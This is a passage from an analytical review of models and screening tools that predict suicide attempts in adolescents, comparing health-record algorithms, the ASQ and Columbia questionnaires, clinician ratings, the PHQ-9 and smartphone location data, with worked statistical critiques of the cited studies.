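$$\text{score} = \sum_j \log\frac{\text{share of patients with an attempt who have fact } j}{\text{share of other patients who have fact } j}$$

A fact that is more common among patients who attempted suicide adds points to a patient's score, and one that is less common subtracts them. The method is called "naive" because it treats the facts as unrelated, so a diagnosis of depression and an antidepressant prescription both count in full. But the score is quick to calculate, even with about 30,000 possible predictors.

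Each health system used the same program to fit the points to a random half of its patients, then tested the result on the other half. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. At Boston Children's Hospital it was 0.72, and at a specificity of 90% the model found 37% of the patients who attempted suicide, an average of 1.3 years before the attempt. Only about 1% of the patients it flagged there had a coded attempt, because just 0.34% of all patients there had one.

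The same method worked about equally well at all five sites, but this doesn't show that a model trained at one site can be used at another. The weights differed enough to make that risky. A diagnosis of severe recurrent depression with psychotic symptoms multiplied the odds of an attempt by 15.8 at the children's hospital, but by about 3.7 at the other sites. A prescription for levonorgestrel, a hormonal contraceptive, was associated with higher odds at the children's hospital (1.9 times) and lower odds elsewhere (0.7 times on average). If the children's hospital used a model from the other sites unchanged, the model would probably lower a patient's risk score for this prescription when it should raise it. Barak-Corren and colleagues therefore recommend sharing the modeling process instead of a fixed model.

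Refitting the model requires data on enough suicide attempts. Boston Children's Hospital had 968 usable cases from eight years of records covering 286,078 patients. At the same rate, a hospital with 10,000 patients would have about 34 cases.

Refitting the model at another hospital also cannot correct a label that means something different there. Clinicians chose the codes that count as a suicide attempt by reading the notes of 520 patients at Partners HealthCare in Boston, where the codes were right more than 70% of the time. The other sites used the same codes, but children and adults may receive them for different reasons.

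### Moving a model unchanged

In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested the all-ages models that Simon and colleagues had developed in seven health systems. They applied the models, without refitting them, to 755,322 visits at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts between 2017 and 2025. The patients were 13 or older, and a suicide attempt followed 1,141 of the visits (0.15%) within 90 days. The researchers then fitted new logistic regressions to the local data.

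| Model | AUC, primary care visits | AUC, mental health visits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Original predictors, new weights | 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| All 320 predictors, new weights | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.89 to 0.92 |

The ranges cover models fitted with and without extra weight on the rare visits that preceded a suicide attempt. In the original health systems, the AUC for attempts after mental health visits was 0.851, so the unchanged model's AUC fell by about 0.20.

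The new location may not be the only reason for the loss, because the years and the diagnosis codes also differed. The original data came from before October 2015, when US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the codes, and the UMass data came from afterward. Penfold and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models of this kind performed well in other health systems, so a poor result is not inevitable.

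The evidence on teenagers is also limited. Patients aged 13 to 17 made only 5% of the UMass visits, and Josselyn and colleagues report no separate AUC for them.

The benefit of refitting is probably smaller than it appears in the table. For mental health visits, the team's gradient-boosted trees had an AUC of 0.98, a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 99%, which means about 174 correct alerts and 2 false ones among 151,819 test visits. By comparison, when Penfold and colleagues flagged the 1% of adolescents' mental health visits with the highest scores, 11% of the alerts were correct.

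Leakage is a likely explanation. The paper describes a random split by visit and does not mention keeping each patient's visits together. About 42% of visits went into the training set and 35% into the test set, with the rest used for tuning. If a patient had four mental health visits in the 90 days before an attempt, the chance that at least one landed in the training set and at least one in the test set is

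$$1 - 0.58^4 - 0.65^4 + 0.23^4 \approx 0.71$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no visit was in the training set and that none was in the test set. The last term adds back the chance that all four were in the tuning set, which was subtracted twice. Visits a week apart have nearly identical records, so a flexible model could identify the patient instead of learning what predicts risk. But leakage cannot explain the unchanged model's poor result, because that model had not been trained on the UMass data.

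Josselyn and colleagues also report that refitting raised the positive predictive value in primary care by 75 percentage points and sensitivity by 30, but these gains came from different models. The model with a positive predictive value of 78% flagged only 9% of the visits that preceded an attempt, while the model with a sensitivity of 55% had a positive predictive value of 1%.

The team also tested models in departments other than the ones they were trained in. Gradient-boosted trees trained on mental health visits had an AUC of 0.79 in primary care, almost the same as trees trained on primary care visits (0.80). But at the standard threshold of 50% predicted risk, the transferred model flagged none of the visits that preceded an attempt, while the local model flagged 22%. The researchers concluded that models do not transfer well between departments. The similar AUCs suggest that in this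 case the transferred model ranked visits by risk about as well as the local one and only needed a new threshold, which a clinic could choose. However, some patients probably had visits in both departments, so this test may also have had leakage between training and test data.

### One model for all ages or one for adolescents

A health system that already uses a model for all ages has to decide whether teenagers need a separate one. *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths among adolescents following outpatient visits*, by Penfold and colleagues, compared three options on the same validation visits by 13- to 17-year-olds.

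| Model | AUC, mental health visits | AUC, primary care visits |
|---|---|---|
| All-ages model, unchanged | 0.796 | 0.855 |
| All-ages predictors, weights refitted to adolescents | 0.794 | 0.850 |
| New model, adolescents only | 0.795 | 0.842 |

The differences between the unchanged model and the new model are too small to matter, and the confidence intervals overlap. At the threshold that flags about the top 5% of mental health visits, the unchanged model flagged 27.4% of the visits that were followed by a suicide attempt, and the new model flagged 26.5%.

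This is compatible with the different weights at Boston Children's Hospital. Many predictors in a health record overlap, so two models can weight them differently and still rank patients in much the same order. The all-ages model was also trained partly on data from adolescents.

Penfold and colleagues point out that a health system could then maintain two models, one for mental health visits and one for primary care, instead of separate models for each age group. The finding comes from adolescents in the health systems where the all-ages model was developed, so it is not evidence that the model would work for teenagers elsewhere or for children under 13. The all-ages model may also have had a small advantage because it was developed on data from the same systems and years. Unless the researchers kept the original split between training and validation data, some of the validation visits had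 also been used to train it.

### Why performance falls over time

A model's weights stay the same while the hospital and its patients change. The resulting loss of accuracy is called drift.

Changes in coding are one cause. Barak-Corren and colleagues left out a sixth health system partly because it switched to the new edition of diagnosis codes during the study, so they could not define attempts consistently. A coding change can affect the outcome label as well as the predictors. Penfold and colleagues counted injuries of undetermined intent as probable attempts, citing evidence from the switch that most of these injuries were self-harm. Under the newer, more specific codes, the same injury may receive a different label, so the recorded number of attempts can change even if behavior does not.

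New screening rules can also change what an entry in a health record means. In an invented example, doctors ask about suicidal thoughts only when they are worried about a patient, and 20 of 1,000 patients have such thoughts on record. If 2 of the 20 attempt suicide, the model learns a risk of 10%. The hospital then starts asking everyone, and the number with suicidal thoughts on record rises to 60, of whom 3 attempt suicide. The risk for patients with such thoughts on record is now 5%, but the model still predicts 10%. This problem would affect any model that uses screening answers.

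A hospital's patients may change when it opens a new clinic or accepts another insurance plan, and new treatments may lower the risk that goes with a diagnosis. An effective alert system can also cause drift. If a clinician's response to an alert prevents an attempt, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record, and a model refitted to that record will underestimate the risk that goes with the patient's warning signs.

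If only the base rate of suicide attempts differs at a new hospital, adjusting the model's constant is enough to correct the predicted risks. In the seven original health systems, 0.44% of visits were followed by an attempt, compared with 0.15% at UMass. If the patients were otherwise alike, the original logistic regression would overstate the odds of an attempt at UMass by a factor of about 2.9. Subtracting $\log 2.9 \approx 1.07$ from the constant $b_0$ would correct this, but the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC of 0.65, would stay the same. To improve the ranking, the hospital would have to refit the weights or choose new predictors.

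No one knows how quickly a model for adolescents loses accuracy. Walsh, Su, Penfold and Josselyn and their respective colleagues did not test their models on data from later years. The 2025 review of models based on health records recommends that a hospital decide before launch who will monitor the model, how often to update it and how far its performance may fall before the hospital withdraws it.

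## Comparing the model with screening questions and clinicians

Many hospitals already ask patients about suicide, so a model is worth adding only if it finds patients the questions miss or makes better use of the answers. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to screen patients at risk of suicide with evidence-based tools. But *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* reports that most US health systems have not adopted screening, and that most of the systems that have adopted it use it only for patients with known mental or behavioral health disorders.

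### The screening questions

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) are four yes-or-no questions. They cover whether the patient has wished to be dead in the past few weeks, has felt in that time that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, has thought about killing themselves in the past week, and has ever tried to kill themselves. Any "yes" or unanswered question makes the result positive. A fifth question, about current thoughts of suicide, separates acute from nonacute positive results.

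The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale covers the patient's thoughts, plans, intent and past behavior in more detail. Hospitals can use a brief version to sort patients into low, moderate and high risk. *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* (Arnold, 2025) summarizes guidelines from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense that rate the Columbia scale as the most useful tool for predicting suicidality. The guidelines are not specific to adolescents.

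Evidence that screening questions predict later attempts by young people is fairly new. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* explains that most earlier studies either compared the answers with suicidal thoughts at the same visit or followed only the patients who screened positive. Neither design can show how many later attempts a screen misses.

### Screening and a model in the same patients

*Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* provides the most direct comparison in adolescents. It covers all 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 who visited one children's hospital's emergency department for any reason between September 2019 and August 2021. Staff asked the ASQ first. Patients with a nonacute positive result then answered the brief Columbia scale, and the researchers counted only moderate or high risk as a positive screen. Over the next six months to two and a half years,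 495 patients (2.5%) received treatment for a suicide attempt.

The researchers also fitted a lasso logistic regression to the same patients' records, which went back as far as May 2017. The model used age, sex, insurance type, diagnosis codes and past suicide attempts, and was tested by ten-fold cross-validation. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set its threshold so that it flagged as many patients as screening did.

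| | Screening | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,587 | 1,587 |
| Flagged patients who later attempted suicide | 181 | 251 |
| Sensitivity | 36.5% | 50.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 16% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.06 | 0.19 |

With the same number of alerts as screening, the model found 70 more of the 495 patients who attempted suicide and raised 70 fewer false alarms. Both methods flagged 126 of these patients, the model alone flagged 125, screening alone flagged 55, and neither flagged 189 (38%). The researchers emphasize that the model "uniquely identified" 127% more patients than screening, but that figure compares only the 125 and 55 patients flagged by one method alone. The model found 39% more patients than screening in total.

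A hospital that responded to either kind of alert would have found 306 of the 495, or 62%. This is not directly comparable with the model's 51%, because using both methods flags more patients. Together they could flag as many as 3,048, in which case about 10% of the alerts would be right. The model alone might do as well with a lower threshold.

The model did not find later attempts at the expense of imminent ones. The median time to the attempt was 109 days among patients flagged only by screening and 143 days among those flagged only by the model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

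### What may have favored the model

The study took place at one hospital early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers tested the model only by cross-validation. Unlike the ASQ and the Columbia scale, the model had to be fitted to this hospital's patients, so its advantage could shrink elsewhere.

The researchers counted the 2,321 patients whom staff did not screen as low risk. This had little effect on the results for screening, because only 12 of these patients later attempted suicide. Excluding the unscreened patients raises sensitivity from 36.6% to 37.5% and lowers specificity from 92.7% to 91.7%. Specificity falls because most of the unscreened patients made no attempt and had counted as correct negatives.

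The care that followed a positive screen could matter more, because staff referred patients at moderate or high risk for further assessment and treatment. That care may have prevented some attempts, making correct screens look like false alarms. The researchers do not list this as a limitation.

The overlap between the two methods gives an idea of how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that care prevented a share $d$ of the attempts that patients with positive screens would otherwise have made. Without that care, screening alone would have identified $55/(1-d)$ patients who attempted suicide, and the model alone would still have identified 125. The two methods would tie if

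$$\frac{55}{1-d} = 125, \qquad d = 0.56$$

Care would therefore have had to prevent more than half of these attempts. Ross and colleagues assumed a 17% reduction from safety planning and follow-up calls. If care had that effect, sensitivity without it would have been about 41% for screening and 52% for the model, so prevented attempts probably explain only part of the gap. The calculation assumes that care worked equally well whether or not the model also flagged the patient, and it leaves out any effect of care on the model's training data.

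The model may also have had an advantage because it used diagnosis codes from the screening visit itself. If a patient disclosed suicidal thoughts to the nurse and a doctor then entered a code for them, the model would have benefited from the screening it was being compared with. The researchers checked this by applying the model to patients seen before universal screening began. Most measures did not change significantly, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.19 to 0.14. Screening therefore does not account for most of the model's performance. But a hospital might not have the codes from a visit in time to act on them, whereas a nurse has the screening answers immediately.

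The records also contain information from earlier conversations about suicide. Of the patients the model flagged, 41% had a previous suicide attempt on record and 83% had a code from a category that includes suicidal thoughts. The model's predictions therefore partly reflect what patients had already told clinicians. Less of this information is available for new patients, and at least a quarter of patients in the study had no earlier visit on record. Patients flagged by the model had a median of 11 diagnoses on record, compared with 8 for those flagged by screening.

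This dependence on long records may also have biased the test, because the researchers could see only attempts treated at the same hospital. They argue that the problem is small because more than 90% of patients in an earlier group either made no further hospital visit or returned only to this hospital. But most of that 90% made no further visit. Of the 4,658 patients in that group who visited a hospital again, 1,933 (41%) went to a different one at least once. Teenagers who regularly use this hospital are more likely to have a long record there and to return there after an attempt, so the model may have been partly predicting where an attempt would be treated.

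Even if the model's advantage is real, it is only in predicting future attempts. A screening question also identifies patients who are thinking about suicide now, and they need help whether or not they would go on to make an attempt.

### Why other studies found much higher sensitivity for screening

In an earlier comparison in children, by contrast, the ASQ and a model based on records performed similarly. The study covered 13,420 patients aged 8 to 18 at one urban emergency department, of whom 141 returned within three months because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt. The ASQ identified 67% of them and the model identified 60%, but the model's AUC was slightly higher (0.78 compared with 0.75).

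That model had much less information. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* points out that the earlier model's diagnoses came from a single emergency visit, whereas the newer model could use up to four years of records. The earlier model's sensitivity rose to 72% when the team added whether the first visit was for suicidal thoughts or an attempt.

Combining the ASQ result with the record data worked best. Sensitivity reached 78%, and the share of other patients wrongly flagged rose only from 16% to 17%. This small rise in false alarms makes the result better evidence for using both methods than the 62% from the newer study.

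Brent, Horowitz and colleagues (2023) reported a much higher sensitivity for the ASQ in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents*. They gave it to 2,740 patients aged 12 to 17 in 15 emergency departments and interviewed the adolescents, their parents or both by phone three months later. In those three months, 163 adolescents (5.9%) attempted suicide, 155 of whom had screened positive.

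| Study | Positive screen | Patients positive | Outcome | Follow-up | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* | Moderate or high risk after two steps | 8% | Attempt coded at the same hospital | 6 months to 2.5 years | 37% | 93% |
| Earlier urban study | Any "yes" on the ASQ | About 16% | Return to the same department for suicidal thoughts or an attempt | 3 months | 67% | 84% |
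| Brent and colleagues | Any "yes" or missing answer on the ASQ | 44% | Attempt reported in an interview | 3 months | 95% | 59% |

The different cutoffs explain much of the gap. The two-step procedure counted a patient as negative if they said yes to an ASQ question but then scored low on the Columbia scale. Brent and colleagues counted every such patient as positive, so their screen missed few attempts but wrongly flagged 41% of the adolescents who did not attempt suicide. Its positive predictive value was 13%, only slightly above the two-step screen's 11%, even though attempts were more than twice as common in their sample.

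The cutoff cannot be the whole explanation, because the urban study used nearly the same one. The mix of patients also differed. By design, 40% of the adolescents in Brent and colleagues' study had come to the emergency department with a psychiatric complaint, and these patients made 149 of the 163 suicide attempts. Most of them screened positive whether or not they later attempted suicide.

The comparison also depends on the length of follow-up. Three of the four ASQ questions cover the past few days or weeks, so the answers should predict suicide attempts over the next three months better than over the next two years. A teenager who becomes suicidal a year after the visit may have truthfully answered "no" to every question. The model's predictors, such as a history of depression, go out of date more slowly.

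How researchers learn about attempts also affects the result. Of the 163 adolescents with an attempt in Brent and colleagues' study, 68 reported no emergency visit or hospital stay for suicidal thoughts or behavior, so a study based on hospital records would probably have missed their attempts. Interviews can also miss attempts. An adolescent who hides suicidal thoughts from a nurse may also hide an attempt from an interviewer three months later, and then counts as a correct negative. Parents' reports would catch only some of these cases, so the true sensitivity is probably below 95%. The estimate is also less certain because 30% of participants were lost before the follow-up.

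This evidence doesn't show that the ASQ would outperform the newer model. To test that, researchers would have to set the model to flag 44% of patients too and compare both methods on the same interviews.

### Where a model could add most

The overall sensitivity in Brent and colleagues' study combines two groups of patients for whom the ASQ performed very differently. Among the 1,635 adolescents who came with a physical complaint, the ASQ had an AUC of 0.88. It flagged 13 of the 14 who attempted suicide and 17% of the others. The sensitivity is uncertain because there were only 14 attempts, but a model has little room to improve on the ASQ's four free questions in this group.

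Among the 1,105 patients with a psychiatric complaint, the ASQ had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. It flagged 95% of those who attempted suicide but also 82% of those who did not, so a psychiatrist can learn very little from a positive result.

Asking more questions improved prediction. Brent and colleagues also tested the Computerized Adaptive Screen for Suicidal Youth (CASSY), which selects each question based on the answers so far. Patients answer an average of 11 questions from a pool of 72, and the CASSY estimates the probability of an attempt within three months. Its AUC among psychiatric patients was 0.72. The CASSY is itself a statistical model fitted to past patients' outcomes, so a hospital can use a model to select the questions patients are asked and combine their answers.

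### Clinicians' judgments with and without a model

Clinicians can consider a patient's behavior during the interview and what the family says, as well as the patient's answers. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, tested how well clinicians' conclusions predict suicide attempts. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarizes their results for 89,957 patients aged 5 and over, whom 2,577 clinicians assessed between 2019 and 2023.

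The clinicians conducted a structured interview and then rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then fitted models to the 87 items the clinicians had recorded during the assessment. The outcome was an emergency visit coded as a suicide attempt within 90 days.

| Setting | Patients with an attempt | AUC of the clinician's rating | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
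| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models did better in all three settings, but they still depended on clinicians, because every item they used came from a clinician's interview. The result suggests that clinicians collect useful information but lose some of it when they reduce it to one rating. The study did not test whether the rest of the health record would improve the predictions.

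The comparison may also exaggerate the clinicians' errors. A four-level rating gives many patients the same score, and the AUC gives only half credit for each tied pair, whereas a model can give every patient a different score. Clinicians also act on their ratings, so as with screening, a high rating can look like an error when it led them to prevent an attempt.

Nonacs reports no separate results for minors. The AUCs come from patients aged 5 and older, and they do not show how well clinicians judge adolescents or how much a model would help them.

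Research in adults provides some evidence for combining sources. In the emergency department study of 1,818 adults mentioned earlier (*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*), Nock, Millner and colleagues found that a short patient questionnaire improved the prediction of attempts. Adding health records or the clinician's assessment improved it further.

However, the systematic review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) concludes that the algorithms predict no better than traditional risk scales and that they classify as low risk more than half of the people who later die by suicide or go to hospital for self-harm. It finds no reason to change clinical guidelines. The review pools results from different studies, so differences between their patients and thresholds can hide or create a difference between the methods.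 The emergency department comparison avoids this problem by using both methods on the same patients, but it is one study from one hospital. Even the better method in that study missed 49% of the patients who attempted suicide, which is consistent with the review's finding that algorithms miss many people at risk.

### What a questionnaire can do by itself

Some clinics already collect enough questionnaire answers to build a model without the rest of the health record. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues (2024) studied 130,028 outpatients aged 12 to 17 at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia who had completed a teenage version of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. This version adds four questions about depression over the past year, difficulty with daily life, serious suicidal thoughts in the past month and any past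 suicide attempt. The researchers used health records only to identify the outcome, a first coded suicide attempt within a year of the last questionnaire. Of the patients studied, 549 (0.4%) had one.

A model using all 13 answers had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for both a model using only the original nine and a simple total of those nine. A model limited to three variables, reselected in each round of training, had an AUC of 0.79. The best three overall were a past attempt, depression over the past year and recent serious suicidal thoughts. The fitted model improved only a little on the simple total, and most of that improvement came from the added questions.

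Predictions for the near future were more accurate. The 13-answer model had an AUC of 0.88 for attempts within 30 days, although only 59 patients attempted suicide in that time. Its AUC fell to 0.80 over a year, which fits the idea that answers about recent feelings go out of date.

Of the patients who later attempted suicide, 68% had answered "not at all" when asked about thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Some may have hidden their thoughts, but others may not have had any yet, since the median time from the questionnaire to the attempt was 172 days. Questions about depression can still identify some of these teenagers. With the other answers held equal, patients who reported depression over the past year had about three times the rate of later attempts as those who did not.

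Of the patients who reported on the questionnaire that they had thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day, only 4.8% had a recorded suicide attempt within a year. This was the highest positive predictive value of any single answer or common screening rule that Tsui and colleagues tested, but the answer identified only about one in twenty of the patients who attempted suicide.

### What a detailed clinical assessment adds

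A specialist clinic can ask far more than 13 questions. *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning* (Hertel, Strahm and colleagues, 2026) used structured interviews and questionnaires from 255 outpatients aged 12 to 17 at a clinic in Heidelberg, Germany, for adolescents who injure themselves or take serious risks. Half of these patients had already attempted suicide, and 96 (38%) made an attempt over the next two years.

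The researchers gave their models 44 facts about each patient, including symptoms, childhood experiences and how likely the patient thought future self-injury was. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.72, and the best method, an elastic net, had 0.79. Other studies got AUCs at least as high from much less detailed data, but the task was harder here because nearly all the patients had serious risk factors.

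The elastic net had a positive predictive value of 67%, much higher than that of any other model for adolescents discussed so far. Most of the difference comes from the base rate. At the 2.5% base rate of the emergency department study, the model's sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 82% would give a positive predictive value of about 7%.

The unflagged patients are a bigger concern in this clinic because about 24% of them attempted suicide within two years. A low score would therefore not justify giving a patient less care. Hertel and colleagues conclude that such predictions are not yet accurate enough for clinical use. They did not test the models at another clinic, and they excluded patients who were acutely suicidal at the first assessment.

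Clinicians can learn two of the top predictors by asking the patient. A previous suicide attempt was the most important predictor for all four methods, and patients' own estimates of how likely they were to injure themselves in the future also ranked near the top.

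## Judging predictions of suicidal events from phone location

A phone records its location all day, so it might show when a particular teenager's risk rises between clinic visits. The main study of this idea in adolescents, *Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* (Auerbach, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), links extra time at home to a higher chance of a suicidal event in the following week, but the link is too weak to use as an alarm.

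### Turning coordinates into daily measures

Auerbach and colleagues collected coordinates through EARS, an app that participants installed on their own phones, and calculated homestay, distance travelled and location entropy for each day.

The researchers measured homestay as the time the phone spent each day within 200 meters of home, which they took to be the place where the phone spent the most time between 2 and 6 a.m. over the whole study. In a dense neighborhood, that area may include a friend's apartment or the school.

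Distance travelled is the number of kilometers the phone travels in a day. A teenager who takes a bus across the city to school travels much farther than one who lives next door to the school, even if their days are otherwise alike.

Location entropy measures how evenly a person divides the day among different places. The usual formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time spent at place $i$. A teenager who spends 12 hours at home, 8 at school and 4 at a friend's house has an entropy of 1.01, using natural logarithms. One who spends 22 hours at home and 2 at a shop has an entropy of 0.29. The result is the same whether the places are a street apart or an hour apart.

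Depressed teenagers often lose interest in activities and see less of their friends, so they might stay home more, travel less and visit fewer places. Auerbach and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked greater homestay and lower entropy to more severe depressive symptoms. (Similar measures might also pick up avoidance in people with PTSD.)

Homestay does not show what a teenager does at home or why. *The effects of family support and smartphone-derived homestay on daily mood* (Bitran, Sritharan and colleagues, 2024) notes that sexual and gender minority adolescents have an especially high risk of depression when their home is unsupportive. A long weekend indoors could be stressful for one of them but restful for another teenager.

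### What preceded the suicidal events

The 186 participants were 13 to 18 years old, with a mean age of 16.4, and lived around New York City or Pittsburgh. About 80% were girls. All had a current psychiatric disorder, and 28% had attempted suicide in the past year. The researchers excluded anyone at imminent risk of an attempt, then followed each participant for six months between November 2018 and October 2023.

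The researchers identified 33 suicidal events in 20 participants through weekly surveys and interviews after one, three and six months. These included 8 actual attempts, 12 aborted attempts, 11 suicide-related emergency visits and 7 psychiatric admissions. These numbers add up to more than 33 because the researchers counted an attempt and a hospital visit or admission close in time as one event. Most of the events were not actual attempts, and the researchers did not analyze attempts separately.

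The team averaged each measure over weeks running from Wednesday to Tuesday and compared every week with the participant's own average. The table shows how the odds of each outcome in the following week changed when a measure was one standard deviation above that average. Suicidal ideation means reporting frequent thoughts of suicide or a plan in the weekly survey.

| Measure | Odds ratio for a suicidal event (95% interval) | Odds ratio for suicidal ideation (95% interval) |
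|---|---|---|
| Homestay | 1.99 (1.15 to 3.45) | 0.98 (0.73 to 1.31) |
| Location entropy | 1.42 (0.89 to 2.25) | 0.92 (0.69 to 1.23) |
| Distance travelled | 1.43 (0.90 to 2.28) | 1.15 (0.84 to 1.57) |

Only the link between homestay and suicidal events was statistically significant. The researchers had expected events to follow weeks with less travel and lower entropy, but both estimates were in the opposite direction. Both intervals include no effect, so these estimates are not evidence for or against withdrawal.

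Homestay predicted suicidal events in the following week but not suicidal ideation, which is also odd. If extra time at home reflected growing distress, suicidal thoughts should become more frequent too. Homestay was associated with ideation in the same week (odds ratio 1.47). Missing answers may explain part of the difference, because participants completed only 41% of the weekly surveys. The analysis of ideation used 1,618 weeks, compared with 3,769 for suicidal events.

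The timing gives some support to the main finding. Homestay was also higher in the week of an event (odds ratio 1.80), but homestay two or three weeks earlier was not significantly linked to events. The main result persisted when the researchers used simpler models or recorded the dates of events differently.

The evidence is still weak. The estimate and its standard error give a p-value of about 0.014, which would remain significant after a strict correction for testing three location measures, but not after the same correction for all six comparisons in the table. Homestay may also have risen because someone already knew about the danger. A parent who hears about suicidal thoughts may keep a teenager home from school and arrange an emergency visit a few days later. In that case, the family would learn nothing new from an alert based on homestay.

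### Who is at risk and when

The model separates differences between people from changes within one person. If $x_{it}$ is the homestay of participant $i$ in week $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is that participant's average, the log odds of an event in the next week are

$$b_0 + u_i + b_W(x_{it} - \bar{x}_i) + b_B\bar{x}_i$$

plus terms for the other measures and time in the study. The weight $b_W$ shows whether risk rises when a person stays home more than usual. The weight $b_B$ shows whether people who generally stay home more have a higher risk. The term $u_i$ allows for other differences in risk between participants.

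Suppose one girl usually spends 13 hours a day at home and another spends 18. In a week when both average 16 hours a day, that is unusually high for the first girl and unusually low for the second. A model that used only the raw hours would treat the two girls' weeks as the same.

The odds ratio of 1.99 comes from $b_W$. The between-person odds ratio was 1.50 (interval 0.42 to 5.31), so the study cannot show whether teenagers who generally stay home more have a higher or lower risk of suicidal events. Participants with higher average homestay did report more suicidal ideation.

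Auerbach and colleagues also tested whether location data from the first month could identify the participants who would have a suicidal event over the next five months. They trained models on 129 participants, tested them on 56, and repeated this with 10,000 random splits. No model did better than chance, including those that used suicidal ideation at the start of the study, age and sex. Only 16 participants had an event in those five months, so a typical test group contained about five of them, and a model would have had to be very accurate to be distinguishable from chance.

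### Why doubled odds do not make a useful alarm

The study recorded 33 suicidal events in about 4,750 weeks of follow-up, an average weekly risk of 0.7%. Doubling the odds raises that risk to 1.4%, so about 986 of every 1,000 weeks at the higher risk would pass without a suicidal event. The average weekly risk of an actual attempt was about 0.17%. If homestay also doubled the odds of an attempt, which nobody has tested, the weekly risk would be about 1 in 300.

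Nine out of ten participants had no event, so the model gives most people a risk much lower than the average and a few people a much higher one. In the researchers' graph of risk against homestay, every estimate is below 1%. The model's constant of −9.59 corresponds to a weekly risk of about 0.007% for a participant with typical values, and doubling that gives 0.014%.

The next table shows what an alarm would do in a hypothetical 10,000 weeks of monitoring with 70 suicidal events. It assumes that weekly homestay follows a bell curve around each person's average, that everyone starts with the same risk, and that the odds ratio of 1.99 is exactly right.

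| Alert when homestay is | Alerts | Alerts before an event | Events missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the person's average | 5,000 | 53 | 17 | 1.1% |
| More than 1 standard deviation above | 1,587 | 26 | 44 | 1.7% |
| More than 2 standard deviations above | 228 | 7 | 63 | 2.9% |

With the middle threshold, a teenager would set off about four alerts in six months. About one in 60 alerts would come before a suicidal event, and the alarm would still miss more than half of the events.

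Under the same assumptions, an odds ratio converts directly into an AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\log 1.99}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.69$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.85 would require an odds ratio of about 4.3 for each standard deviation. A doubling of the odds may sound large, but the homestay values before events still overlap heavily with those in ordinary weeks.

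Auerbach and colleagues measured slightly lower accuracy. They fitted models to each participant's first three months and tested them on the last three. The model that used only homestay had an AUC of 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.78, which is just compatible with guessing. Four other models, including one that added facts about the participant to homestay, did no better than chance. The 0.64 is likely to be partly luck because it is the best of five results.

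The test also covered only later weeks from the same teenagers, not new patients. A working alarm would have less information than the researchers had. They identified each participant's home using data from the whole study period, and a participant's six-month average includes weeks after an alert would be due. In the first month, an app could compare each week with only two or three others.

### Missing days, holidays and second homes

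The phones supplied location data on about three-quarters of days. Auerbach and colleagues dropped 1,150 weeks that had fewer than three days of data, and an alarm that followed the same rule would give no warnings in such weeks. *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures* explains that data can go missing because a phone is uncharged or loses its connection.

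A week's average can be misleading even if it meets the three-day minimum. Suppose a teenager spends 14 hours at home on school days and 20 on weekend days. A complete week averages 15.7 hours. If the phone records only Saturday, Sunday and Monday, the average is 18 hours, and homestay seems to have risen by more than two hours although the teenager's routine hasn't changed. The researchers got similar results with other ways of handling missing data, so missing days probably don't explain their finding, but they could easily trigger a false alert for an individual patient.

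Missing data would be a worse problem if phones stopped recording just as risk rose. Bloom, Lan and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in 179 adolescents from the same project in *Identifying factors impacting missingness within smartphone-based research*. Time in the study, weekends and summer explained more of the missing data than symptoms did. Changes in missing data neither preceded nor followed changes in suicidal ideation. This is reassuring, but the analysis of changes over time covered thoughts and symptoms, not attempts.

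School holidays raise homestay for almost everyone. In the example above, a week without school could raise the average from 15.7 hours to 20. Influenza or a rainy week can do the same. The study period also included the COVID-19 lockdowns. An app could adjust for the school calendar, but it could not account for a fever unless the user reported it.

A teenager with separated parents may have two homes. If the app recognizes only one and the teenager switches homes every week, measured homestay rises every second week for no clinical reason. Auerbach and colleagues repeated their analysis with several possible home locations and found largely the same association. A clinic would still have to set up each patient's home locations correctly.

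The type of phone affects what an app can record. In *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*, keyboard data were missing on 49% of days for iPhone users and 13% for Android users. This matters most for systems that combine location with other sensors, because a model may receive different data from two teenagers who behave the same way.

### Results from other phone sensors

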